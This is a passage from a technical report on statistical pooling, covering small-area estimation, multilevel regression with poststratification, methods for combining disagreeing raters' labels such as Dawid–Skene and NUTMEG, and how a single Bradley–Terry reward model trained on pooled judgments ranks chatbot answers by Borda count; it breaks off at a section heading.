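### Testing for area effects before including them

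If the predictors are good enough, areas may have no effects of their own worth estimating. Datta, Hall and Mandal (2011), in *Model Selection by Testing for the Presence of Small-Area Effects*, proposed testing for this first. Their test is the usual one for differences between several groups, except that it measures each area's distance from its own prediction instead of from a common mean. If the test rejects the hypothesis that τ² is zero, every area gets the Fay–Herriot estimate, which is still partially pooled. Otherwise, every area gets the synthetic estimate.

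Molina, Rao and Datta (2015), in *Small area estimation under a Fay-Herriot model with preliminary testing*, simulated the procedure with 15 areas, V = 1, values of τ² from 0.01 to 1, and significance thresholds from 5% to 50%. They ran each combination 10,000 times. Testing first gave smaller errors only when the threshold was strict and τ² was less than about a tenth of V. Differences that small are hard to estimate, so ignoring them adds less error than trying to measure them. With thresholds of 20% or more, testing first gave almost the same results as always using Fay–Herriot, and they suggest that one might as well always use it.

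A strict test is riskier when areas differ more. If the variance between areas (τ²) equals the sampling variance (V), each area's own data should get half the weight. But with 15 areas, a test at the 5% level misses the differences 38% of the time, and each area's own data then get no weight.

The test was more useful for estimating the size of the errors. The usual formula was wrong by more than 50% on average when τ² was below a fifth of V, mostly because it overstated the error. Molina and colleagues switched to the synthetic estimator's simpler formula whenever a test at the 20% level found no area effects, which cut the discrepancy to about 10% for τ² of 0.1 or more. The intervals did not improve, and were too narrow for some values of τ².

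Survey practitioners often want to give an area's own data at least some weight. One method ensures this by multiplying the likelihood by τ², which keeps the estimate of τ² above zero, much as Chung and colleagues' penalty does. In the simulations, this method produced clearly larger errors when the true τ² was small. Molina and colleagues recommend it only when the ordinary estimate of τ² is zero.

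A single test for area effects also lets one unusual area determine how all the others are estimated. Datta and Mandal (2015), in *Small Area Estimation With Uncertain Random Effects*, applied such a test to 1999 child poverty data for the 50 states and Washington, DC. The test rejected the hypothesis of no area effects, with a p-value of 0.025, but the p-value rose to 0.284 when they left out Massachusetts. That one state was therefore the reason for giving more weight to each area's own data in all 51 estimates.

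Their alternative applies a spike-and-slab prior to each state separately, with a 20% prior chance that a state has an effect of its own. Unlike under Fay–Herriot, a state's weight depends on how far its figure is from the prediction, as well as on V and τ². If τ² equals V, a figure one standard error from the prediction gets a weight of 9%, one at three standard errors gets 31%, and one at four gets 45%, while Fay–Herriot would give all of them 50%. The probability of a separate effect rose to 83% for Massachusetts and stayed below 30% for every other state.

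Datta and Mandal checked the results against the 2000 census, which asked about income in 1999. The survey figures were off by 2.7 percentage points on average, the Fay–Herriot estimates by 1.1 and the new estimates by 1.0. Errors exceeded 2 points in 26 states with the survey figures, 8 with Fay–Herriot and 4 with the new method. Massachusetts was one of those four. Its survey figure was far above its prediction, and even the model that identified it as different pulled its estimate too low.

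### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Political scientists use a related method, multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), to estimate opinion in each US state from a single national poll. They first fit a partial-pooling model to individual answers, with terms for the respondent's state and for characteristics such as age, sex, race and education. As in Fay–Herriot, the model pulls each state's term towards a prediction based on something known about the state, such as its vote in the last presidential election. They then average the model's predictions for each type of person, weighted by the census count of that type in the state. If 60% of a state's adults have no degree, and the model estimates that 40% of them and 70% of graduates support a policy, the state's estimate is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52%, whatever the mix of people who answered the poll.

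A poll of 1,500 people would include fewer than 20 respondents in about half the states. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested whether MRP can make up for such small state samples. They found 89 policy questions that at least 25,000 people had answered, and treated each set of answers as the whole population. For each question they drew 200 samples of 1,500, ran MRP on each, and compared the estimates with the states' averages in the full data.

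The average correlation between estimated and actual state opinion ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 depending on the question, with a median of 0.56. The method did well on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, where the average was 0.81, and worse on the other questions, where it was 0.51. The individual characteristics in the model had little to do with its success. What mattered was how well the state-level predictors tracked the opinion, and how much of the variation in opinion lay between states. Buttice and Highton confirmed this with simulated populations, which gave these average correlations:

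| Share of variation in opinion that lies between states | Weak state predictors | Strong state predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 4% | 0.61 | 0.87 |

With so few respondents per state, the model gives little weight to their answers, so most of the differences between the state estimates come from the predictors. Even if the predictors have little to do with the question, the results can look like a plausible map of opinion. Buttice and Highton don't recommend going back to direct estimates, which usually did even worse. Increasing the sample to 10,000 respondents raised the average correlation over all questions from 0.58 to 0.75.

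Jeff Lax, Justin Phillips and Yair Ghitza replied in *Mister P* (Gelman, 2013) that the test had been too harsh. Even a survey of 25,000 people has few respondents in the smallest states, so some of the apparent errors came from the "actual" figures. Lax and Phillips estimated that the true correlations were about a third higher. Ghitza recalculated the correlations with census population figures, treating MRP estimates from the full data as the truth, and found an increase of about 40%. Lax and Phillips expected a typical error of 2.7 percentage points with a well-chosen state predictor.

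They also reported that with 1,000 respondents, the spread of the estimates across states is only about 78% of what it should be. Partial pooling normally causes some loss of spread. If the model is right and the weight is w, the standard deviation of the estimated area effects is √w times the true one, so a weight of one half leaves 71% of the spread. Anyone who used such estimates to measure how much groups differ would overestimate how much they agree.

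Both sides accepted that a researcher with one ordinary poll can't tell whether MRP has worked. In a follow-up that Gelman (2013) published, Buttice and Highton said they had tried several ways of judging the estimates without knowing the true values, and none had worked consistently. Lax conceded the difficulty but hoped better diagnostics would reduce it.

### How agencies check their estimates

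Statistical agencies can sometimes check their estimates against a later census. Ghosh reports one such check, which compared three sets of estimates of each state's median income for four-person families in 1979 with census figures. The survey medians were off by $1,090 on average, the Census Bureau's regression estimates by $723, and partially pooled estimates by $451. Income questions may differ between a census and a survey, so Datta and Mandal rescaled the census figures to match the survey's national total before comparing the estimates with them. Such checks are rare because the US census has not included income questions since 2000.

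A second check, called benchmarking, makes the estimates for small areas add up to a more reliable total. If a state's counties add up to 95,000 poor people and the state estimate is 100,000, the Bureau multiplies every county's figure by 100/95. It adjusts the states to the national survey figure in the same way. *Two-stage Benchmarking as Applied to Small Area Estimation* (2013) gives two reasons to benchmark: it offers some protection if the model is wrong, and legislators may not trust estimates that disagree with the published total. Benchmarking adds some error, but *On estimation of mean squared errors of benchmarked empirical Bayes estimators* (2013) shows that this error shrinks in proportion to the number of areas. Benchmarking also corrects only errors that all the areas share. If a model puts 10,000 too many poor people in rural counties and 10,000 too few in cities, the total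 is right and benchmarking changes nothing.

Agencies also publish a measure of error with each estimate. The Bureau's 90% interval for each county accounts for sampling error and the model's lack of fit. Users can see from the intervals which figures are weak, if the intervals are accurate. In Buttice and Highton's simulations, 90% intervals contained the true value between 79% and 91% of the time overall, but the rates for individual states were much more uneven. Where MRP was most accurate, only 28% of states had intervals that contained the true value 85% to 95% of the time. Intervals can therefore be nearly right on average and still mislead people about particular groups.

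### Values have no census

The Bureau can assume that similar counties have similar poverty rates because somebody could, at some expense, do a count and find out if the assumption is wrong for Massachusetts. A chatbot builder has no such check on what Ana wanted. The builder can collect more judgments from her, or hold some back and test whether the estimates predict them, but those are more answers from the same person to the same kind of question. If she picks long answers because they look thorough, but short ones would serve her better, a model could predict every pick and still be wrong about what she wants.

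Opinion polls fall somewhere in between. A pollster who uses MRP to forecast an election soon learns from the vote count how well it worked. For opinions on policy, Buttice and Highton had to treat a larger survey as the truth, which their critics disputed.

Feedback pipelines also have no real equivalent of benchmarking. The natural benchmark would be the average over all raters, but that comes from the same judgments as the estimates it would check. If the pipeline recruited few nurses, the average would underrepresent them too, so adjusting the estimates to match it would not correct the problem.

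Builders also lack predictors as good as tax records. The Bureau's predictors exist for almost every place and measure nearly the same thing as the survey. A builder may know a rater's age, sex and country, but characteristics like these did little to improve MRP's estimates. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* cites a similar result from Pew's earlier work, in which online polls became more accurate when Pew adjusted them on political variables as well as demographic ones. Even accurate group estimates would leave most disagreement unexplained. In Buttice and Highton's more divided simulated populations, 96% of the variation in opinion was between people in the same state.

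## Combining raters' labels: when a disagreement is an error and when it is a difference

There is no census of people's values, so a builder who doubts a rater's label can usually compare it only with other raters' labels. When labels conflict, somebody may have made a mistake, or the raters may want different things. Most methods for combining labels assume in advance how many right answers an item can have, and that assumption determines whether a conflict is treated as an error or a difference.

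### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose someone asks a chatbot: "My father is 81 and drives badly, but he won't give up his car. What should I do?" Answer A is short. It tells the user to take the keys away today and report him to the licensing authority. Answer B is longer. It suggests ways to raise the subject, recommends a driving assessment, and leaves the decision to him. Raters mark which answer is better and by how much. Two of them can give different labels for at least four reasons:

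- A slip: one rater prefers A but clicks B by accident, or has no view and clicks at random.
- A different use of the scale: both raters find B a little better. One marks "B slightly better", while the other keeps that option for clearer differences and marks "about the same".
- A different reading of the task: one rater thinks the job is to judge how thorough each answer is, and picks B. The other thinks it is to judge which advice would end the danger sooner, and picks A. They would agree if the instructions said which to judge.
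- A different value: both raters judge the advice and expect the same consequences from it. One cares more about other people on the road and picks A. The other cares more about the father's independence and picks B.

| Disagreement | Would the rater repeat it later? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually not | More judgments |
| Use of the scale | Yes, on most items | Adjusting for each rater's habits |
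| Reading of the task | Yes | Clearer instructions |
| Value | Yes | Only a change of mind |

A majority vote treats all four as slips. That is harmless for real slips, but it also discards labels that reflect a minority's values. Keeping every label avoids this, but may train a model to reproduce accidental clicks.

Asking the same person again helps to identify slips, but it can't separate differences in how raters read the task from differences in their values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can apply that meaning consistently for months. Statistical models can't separate the two either. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide disagreement into item difficulty, each rater's general tendencies, momentary noise, and stable differences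 in how a rater interprets or evaluates a particular item. That last component includes both readings and values, so a builder who wants to tell them apart has to ask raters how they understood the task.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The classic alternative to majority voting comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often each person who fills in a patient's record makes an error when nobody knows the true entry. The model assumes that every item has one true but unobserved label. Each rater has an error table, which gives the chance that the rater will choose each label for each possible true label, such as "offensive" or "acceptable". The model also assumes that, given an item's true label, the raters' errors are independent of one another.

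A builder who knew the truth could count each rater's errors, and a builder who knew the error tables could work out the most probable truth. Knowing neither, the builder alternates between them:

1. Make a first guess at the truth for every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Fill in each rater's error table as if that guess were right. If a rater called 6 of the 60 "acceptable" items offensive, the entry is 10%.
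3. Recalculate the truth for every item from the error tables. For each possible label, multiply its overall frequency by the chance that each rater would have given the label they did.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For an item i, with π(k) for the overall frequency of label k, the third step is:

P(truth of i is k) ∝ π(k) × the product, over all raters m, of P(m gives the label they gave | truth is k)

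The result is a probability for each label, so in the next round an uncertain item counts partly towards each row of the error table. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure. The raters need not all label every item, and according to Stan's documentation, extending the model to incomplete labels is fairly straightforward.

Unlike majority voting, Dawid–Skene gives more weight to raters who are usually right. It can even use a rater who is usually wrong, by treating that person's "yes" as evidence for "no". *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this on simulated labels whose true categories were known. Two of the twelve simulated raters were adversarial, meaning they did worse than chance. With five labels per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true categories and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. When mediocre raters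 replaced the adversarial ones, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

### Seven raters against three

In that simulation every product really did have one correct category. The model behaves differently when it doesn't.

Suppose ten raters, seven from one community and three from another, label the same 100 posts as offensive or acceptable. Both communities find 40 of the posts offensive and 40 acceptable. The remaining 20 mock the smaller community's religion, and only that community finds them offensive. The raters are equally careful, and each departs from their own community's view on 5% of posts.

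The majority vote follows the seven raters on nearly all of the 20 disputed posts, so the first guess is that 40 posts are offensive and 60 are acceptable. The error tables are then computed against that guess. Each of the other three raters calls about 2 of the 40 undisputed acceptable posts offensive by accident, and 19 of the 20 disputed posts offensive on purpose. Their error tables count all 21 as errors, a rate of 35% on the 60 posts.

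| | Says "offensive" when the model's truth is offensive | Says "offensive" when the model's truth is acceptable | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Each of the three | 95% | 35% | 23% |

These tables determine how much each vote counts in the next step. An "offensive" vote from one of the seven multiplies the odds that the post is offensive by 19 (95/5). The same vote from one of the three multiplies them by only 2.7 (95/35). All three together multiply the odds by 20, about as much as one vote from the larger community. For a typical disputed post, with seven votes for "acceptable" and three for "offensive", the model gives odds of about 67 million to one that the post is acceptable. The first guess hardly changes, and the procedure stops.

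The three raters followed their own standard as reliably as the seven, but the model estimates their error rate as nearly five times as high. Adding more posts of the same kind would only make the 35% estimate more precise. If the builder then removes raters with error rates above 20%, all three are excluded, along with the evidence that the communities differ. If the builder had instead recruited three people from the first community and seven from the second, the first community's raters would appear to miss 35% of offensive posts. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels" because it infers reliability from agreement with other raters.

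A builder who checks the data can find a warning. If the three raters' errors were independent, as the model assumes, all three would wrongly flag the same acceptable post about 4% of the time (0.35³), or on two or three of the 60 posts. They do so on about 17. Errors are unlikely to coincide this often by chance. The raters could still have misread the instructions in the same way, but the builder would know to investigate.

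A more elaborate model doesn't necessarily help. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, a well-known extension that gives each rater an ability and each item a difficulty. GLAD can explain some of the split over the 20 posts by their difficulty, but it still assumes that each post has one right label.

### NUTMEG: one truth per group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes that assumption by allowing each item a separate true label for each group of raters. Each rater has a competence, the chance that they give their group's true label on any item. Otherwise they "spam", drawing a label from their own distribution, which does not depend on the item. The builder has to supply the groups, for example from a questionnaire. In the example above, NUTMEG could give the 20 disputed posts two true labels each and estimate similar competence for all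 ten raters.

In this report's terms, NUTMEG pools completely within each group, counting any departure from the group's label as spam. It hardly pools the labels themselves between groups. Before seeing the data, it treats every label as equally likely for each group, whatever the other groups think. It does share information across items about each rater's reliability.

To test NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, who labelled 500 items. Raters chose between two labels, and each item was labelled five times. The share of divisive items, on which the groups' true labels differed, ranged from zero to 100%, and the average spam rate from zero to 25%. They compared NUTMEG with majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related models that assume each item has one true label.

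The one-truth models recovered the majority's labels well, but their accuracy for the minority fell as divisive items became more common. This is because, with two possible labels, a method that always finds the majority's label is wrong for the minority on every divisive item. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the one-truth model it most resembles.

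NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority. With five raters per item drawn at random from this pool, about a third of items have no minority rater (0.8⁵), and many others have only one. If that person's label is unusual, the model has little evidence to distinguish the group's view from spam. Minority accuracy fell by 4.22% on average as spam rose from zero to 25%. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, and underestimated it when they nearly always did.

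A second simulation varied the size of the minority, with 10% spam and 20% of items divisive. Giving the minority the majority's labels would be right about 80% of the time. NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy with five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of raters, but needed more than 15 to do as well when it made up 10%. Ivey and colleagues therefore advise builders to recruit enough raters from each group rather than just collect more labels. If raters are assigned at random, about a fifth of items (0.9¹⁵) will still have no rater from a 10% minority even with 15 labels per item.

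The simulations favour NUTMEG because the simulated raters behave as the model assumes, with everyone in a group sharing its view, apart from spam. Real groups are less uniform. Ivey and colleagues also used a dataset in which raters with known age, gender, race and education judged how polite or offensive texts were. They trained classifiers on labels combined in different ways and tested how well each predicted the spread of labels from new raters. On politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave the best predictions. On offensiveness, no method, including using all the raw labels, was significantly better than another. They read through the offensiveness items and found most of them highly subjective. For example, some people may object to any vulgar word, even in an encouraging sentence. Ivey and colleagues think that opinions differed, but not along demographic lines.

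To use NUTMEG well, the builder therefore has to know which people agree with each other, not only that people differ. If the groups are wrong, someone who sincerely disagrees with most people of the same age or gender looks like a spammer, just as the three raters did under Dawid–Skene.

### What raters disagree about

How much this matters for reward models depends on how many disagreements are mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of human judgments on pairs of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed on which answer was better, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's diverged. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and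 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted samples of the diverging pairs into ten categories. A pair can belong to several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
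| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| The chatbot's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. Length is the most common source in both datasets, so Ana's three long answers are a typical case. Some disagreements in the table come from different readings of the prompt, such as when one answer to "Pretend you are a postgresql server" describes the software and the other acts it out. Raters' mistakes are most likely in the last row, because one rater may miss an error in an answer that another notices. But two raters can also notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

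The shares are rough estimates. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, so a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. When three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A larger problem is that the coders inferred the sources of disagreement afterwards. If one answer is much longer than the other, length is a plausible reason for any disagreement about the pair, even one caused by an accidental click. The table therefore shows what people could reasonably disagree about, but the raters would have to judge the same pairs again to show how many raters held the view they expressed.

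### How often raters disagree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

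We would expect a match rate of 68% from raters who choose their favourite of two answers 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Four such raters with the same favourite would disagree about a pair 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴). The raters, questions and definitions differ from those in MultiPref, and the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points because it comes from 75 judgments. But the calculation shows that divergence on 39% of pairs is not, by itself, evidence that people want different things.

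The study's solution was to train and test its reward model only on the "much better" judgments. This removes many accidental errors, but it also gives more weight to people who often use the ends of the scale. A rater who rarely calls anything "much better" would contribute almost no data, however stable their preferences.

In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar instability in moral judgments. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, 6% to 20% of answers to a repeated comparison differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the comparison. People were most consistent when nearly every consideration favoured the same patient, and less so when the considerations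 conflicted.

Not all of these changes were slips. Some participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them, and that their choices alone can't show which. A builder should prefer the earlier answers if the participants were tired, and the later ones if they had thought it through.

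Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently raters scored the same items in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same rater had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to the rater having no real preference. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. For instance, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like inattention or confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. Since all 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, these proportions don't apply to disagreements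 in general.

In PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were. When the same rater scored two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, whereas pure noise would have left the averages roughly the same. Removing inconsistent raters therefore raises the average harm score as well as reducing noise, and somebody has to decide whether the consistent half's stricter standard should apply to everyone. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, though Ghafouri and colleagues can't rule out small effects. So judging raters against their own earlier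 answers is less likely to exclude a whole community than judging them against the majority, as Dawid–Skene does. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue for reporting raters' agreement with themselves alongside their agreement with each other.

### When to presume one truth

For arithmetic, a feedback pipeline should presume that there is one right answer. If three of ten raters say that 17 × 24 is 398, they are wrong, even if they all come from the same community. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sorting photographs of cats and dogs. Each animal was one or the other, so most disagreement probably comes from blurred pictures and mistakes. Medical tests and classifications of astronomical images are similar, and researchers have applied the Dawid–Skene model to both, according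 to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

Presuming several truths makes the answers less accurate in such cases. Suppose ten raters are each right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no fact. A majority vote of all ten, with ties settled by a coin toss, is wrong about 2% of the time. If the builder splits them into groups of seven and three that don't really differ on the question, and each group votes separately, the smaller group's answer is wrong about 10% of the time.

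Critics of the one-truth assumption reply that few language tasks have a single right answer, as arithmetic does. Barbara Plank coined "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for plausible differences between labels. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all be right. Labels may differ because the item is ambiguous, the rater is unsure, people sincerely disagree, or several answers are correct.

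Much of the evidence comes from a task that researchers once considered objective, in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked raters to explain their labels and found that they often disagreed because they were judging different parts of what the sentence said. The explanations also showed that in about 13% of cases, raters who chose the same label had understood the text differently.

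*VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate errors from variation in this task. Four raters labelled 500 items and explained their choices, and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after they rejected some of their own labels, and to 0.69 after the others checked them too. The first increase is good evidence of errors, since the raters themselves withdrew the labels. The second is weaker evidence, because colleagues may reject an unusual reading as well as a mistake.

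Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the odds of a label differing from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. But the odds that raters would later reject their own label were about a third lower for ambiguous items. So a method that takes the consensus as the truth would count as errors many labels that the raters stood by. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. They warn that raters who consistently agree with one another may share a shortcut or the same training rather than a legitimate point of view.

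Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that builders should preserve variation in preference data for its own sake, as an expression of the plurality of human values, even when it doesn't improve a model. They still want to remove errors, and they accept that some situations require a single decision. They compare these situations to a court that issues one binding ruling but also publishes the dissenting opinions.

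The evidence on self-consistency complicates this position. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* assumes that people usually give their best judgment, but a person who scores the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 has not expressed three different values. Preserving every label would keep all three scores. The same evidence doesn't support a return to majority voting either, because a majority of unstable answers isn't a settled view.

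Gruber and colleagues point out that both sides can argue in a circle. Builders often take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then cite its subjectivity as a reason to treat the disagreement as real. Someone who presumes one truth can likewise take dissent as a sign of poor raters, then ignore the dissent because the raters are poor. Breaking the circle requires information from outside the original labels, such as a calculator's result for arithmetic, or repeated judgments and explanations for preferences.

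For many chatbot answers, the builder needs both assumptions at once. Suppose answer A about the elderly driver also gives the wrong age for renewing a licence. There is one correct age, which the builder can look up. But there may be several right answers to how much the mistake matters and whether the father's independence should outweigh the risk to others. A single label for "better" mixes these questions, and no method of combining labels can fully separate them afterwards. If raters judge accuracy and preference separately, the builder can presume one right answer about accuracy without presuming one about preference.

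## Presuming agreement: what a single reward model learns from people who differ

Fitting one Bradley–Terry score per answer to everybody's judgments is complete pooling. In the standard method that Liu and colleagues set out, each training record holds a question, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. The record doesn't identify the rater, so two people who disagree look the same as one person who changed her mind. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it uses the same kind of records.

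The fitted scores approach the raters' values as judgments accumulate, provided the raters share the same values. If they differ, the method still gives every answer a score, but the scores may not match any actual person's values. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call such scores the utilities of a "mythical user".

### When one set of scores can fit many raters

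Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply. If medium-length answers beat short ones by 2 to 1, and long answers beat medium ones by 2 to 1, then long answers must beat short ones by 4 to 1. A group of raters can break this rule even if each rater follows it. Suppose half the raters like length, with a score gap of 2 between short and medium and another 2 between medium and long, while the other half have no preference and pick at random. The raters who like length pick medium over short 88% of the time, long over medium 88%, and long over short 98%. For the whole group, the figures are 69%, 69% and 74%. If the first two figures are 69%, the multiplication rule requires the third to be 83%, so no set of three scores can reproduce all three. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar three-answer example to prove that a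 single Bradley–Terry model can't represent every mixture of Bradley–Terry raters.

A single reward model can represent some disagreements among raters. When there are only two answers, any percentage split between them corresponds to some gap in score. With three answers, if half the raters like length and the other half dislike it just as much, every comparison splits 50-50, and a model that gives all three the same score fits perfectly. So a good fit is not evidence that raters agree.

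Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for the model to fit. It fits if and only if the builder can assign each answer to a question a positive number so that, for every pair of answers A and B, A's number divided by B's equals how often A beat B divided by how often B beat A. A builder can guarantee this by drawing each record's winner and loser independently, for instance by taking every winner from a good model and every loser from a bad one. The condition is not guaranteed to hold when people judge ordinary pairs.

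When the condition fails, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, and Pukdee and colleagues show that each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. In the example above, a builder who compares all three pairs equally often gets scores 0.63 apart for neighbouring lengths, which predict 65% for those pairs and 78% for long over short. With the same raters, a builder who compares only neighbouring lengths gets scores 0.80 apart and predicts 83% for long over short.

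### The pooled score ranks answers by Borda count

The model's predictions are wrong for individual pairs but right on average for each answer. When the builder compares all three pairs equally often, the model predicts that long answers beat the other two 65% and 78% of the time, and the true figures are 69% and 74%. Both pairs of numbers average about 71.6%. In general, fitting sets each answer's score so that its average predicted chance of winning equals its average observed chance. A higher score always means a higher average predicted chance, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their observed averages.

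That average is a rescaled version of the Borda count from voting theory, in which a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower. Dividing the candidate's total by the number of voters and again by the number of rivals gives the chance that a random voter prefers the candidate to a random rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled judgments ranks answers by this quantity, whatever the raters' individual values. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity back to Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's.

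The proof of the Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models are trained on limited comparisons and compute all scores from one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others showing that, with shared parameters, a trained model can score answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A. That result shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. The Borda result is therefore best read as a description of the target of pooled training, which a real model may not reach.

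A Borda count favours answers that are acceptable to many people over answers that some love and others hate. It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Someone who loves long answers and sees medium ones as the main competition can help long answers win by picking short over medium, even though they prefer medium.

### A medium-length summary that almost nobody loves

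Shirali and colleagues illustrate the effect with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of rater. Type A strongly favours long summaries, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones. The last row of the table follows from their numbers and the Bradley–Terry formula.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
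| Value to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating a rival | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. Types A and C each prefer it to the short summary by 1 point and pick it 73% of the time. Type B prefers the short summary by 3 points and picks the medium one 5% of the time. Averaged across the three types, the medium summary is picked 50.3% of the time. Type B's preference is three times as strong as either of the others, but it moves the pick rate only about twice as far from 50%, so the two milder preferences narrowly outweigh it.

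The margin is so small that a builder would need about 95,000 comparisons involving the medium summary to distinguish 50.3% from 50% with ordinary confidence. Medium would come last if type C valued it at 0.9 instead of 1. The fitted score gap is only 0.0127, so a chatbot trained with a strong penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour would hardly change. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a weak penalty magnifies small gaps. The formula for the trained chatbot multiplies the odds of medium over short by e^(0.0127 × k), where k rises as the penalty weakens. The odds rise by about 1% at k = 1 and by a factor of 3.6 at k = 100.

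The margin is narrow because of these particular values. If types A and B instead value their favourite length at 10, medium at 3 and the remaining length at 0, while type C stays the same, medium beats each of the other lengths 56% of the time, but its average value is 2.3, compared with 3.3 for the others.

Whether medium is the wrong choice depends on how the builder weighs people. The medium summary gives every type 1 point, while the long one gives type A 4 points and the others nothing, so a builder who cares most about the worst-off would choose medium on purpose. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average because comparisons reveal only the gaps between the values a person assigns to different options. Adding 5 to all of type B's values changes none of B's choices, but it changes who counts as worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives a ranking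 that such shifts can't alter. They accept that choosing the weights is a social and policy question.

### Changing the comparisons can change the ranking

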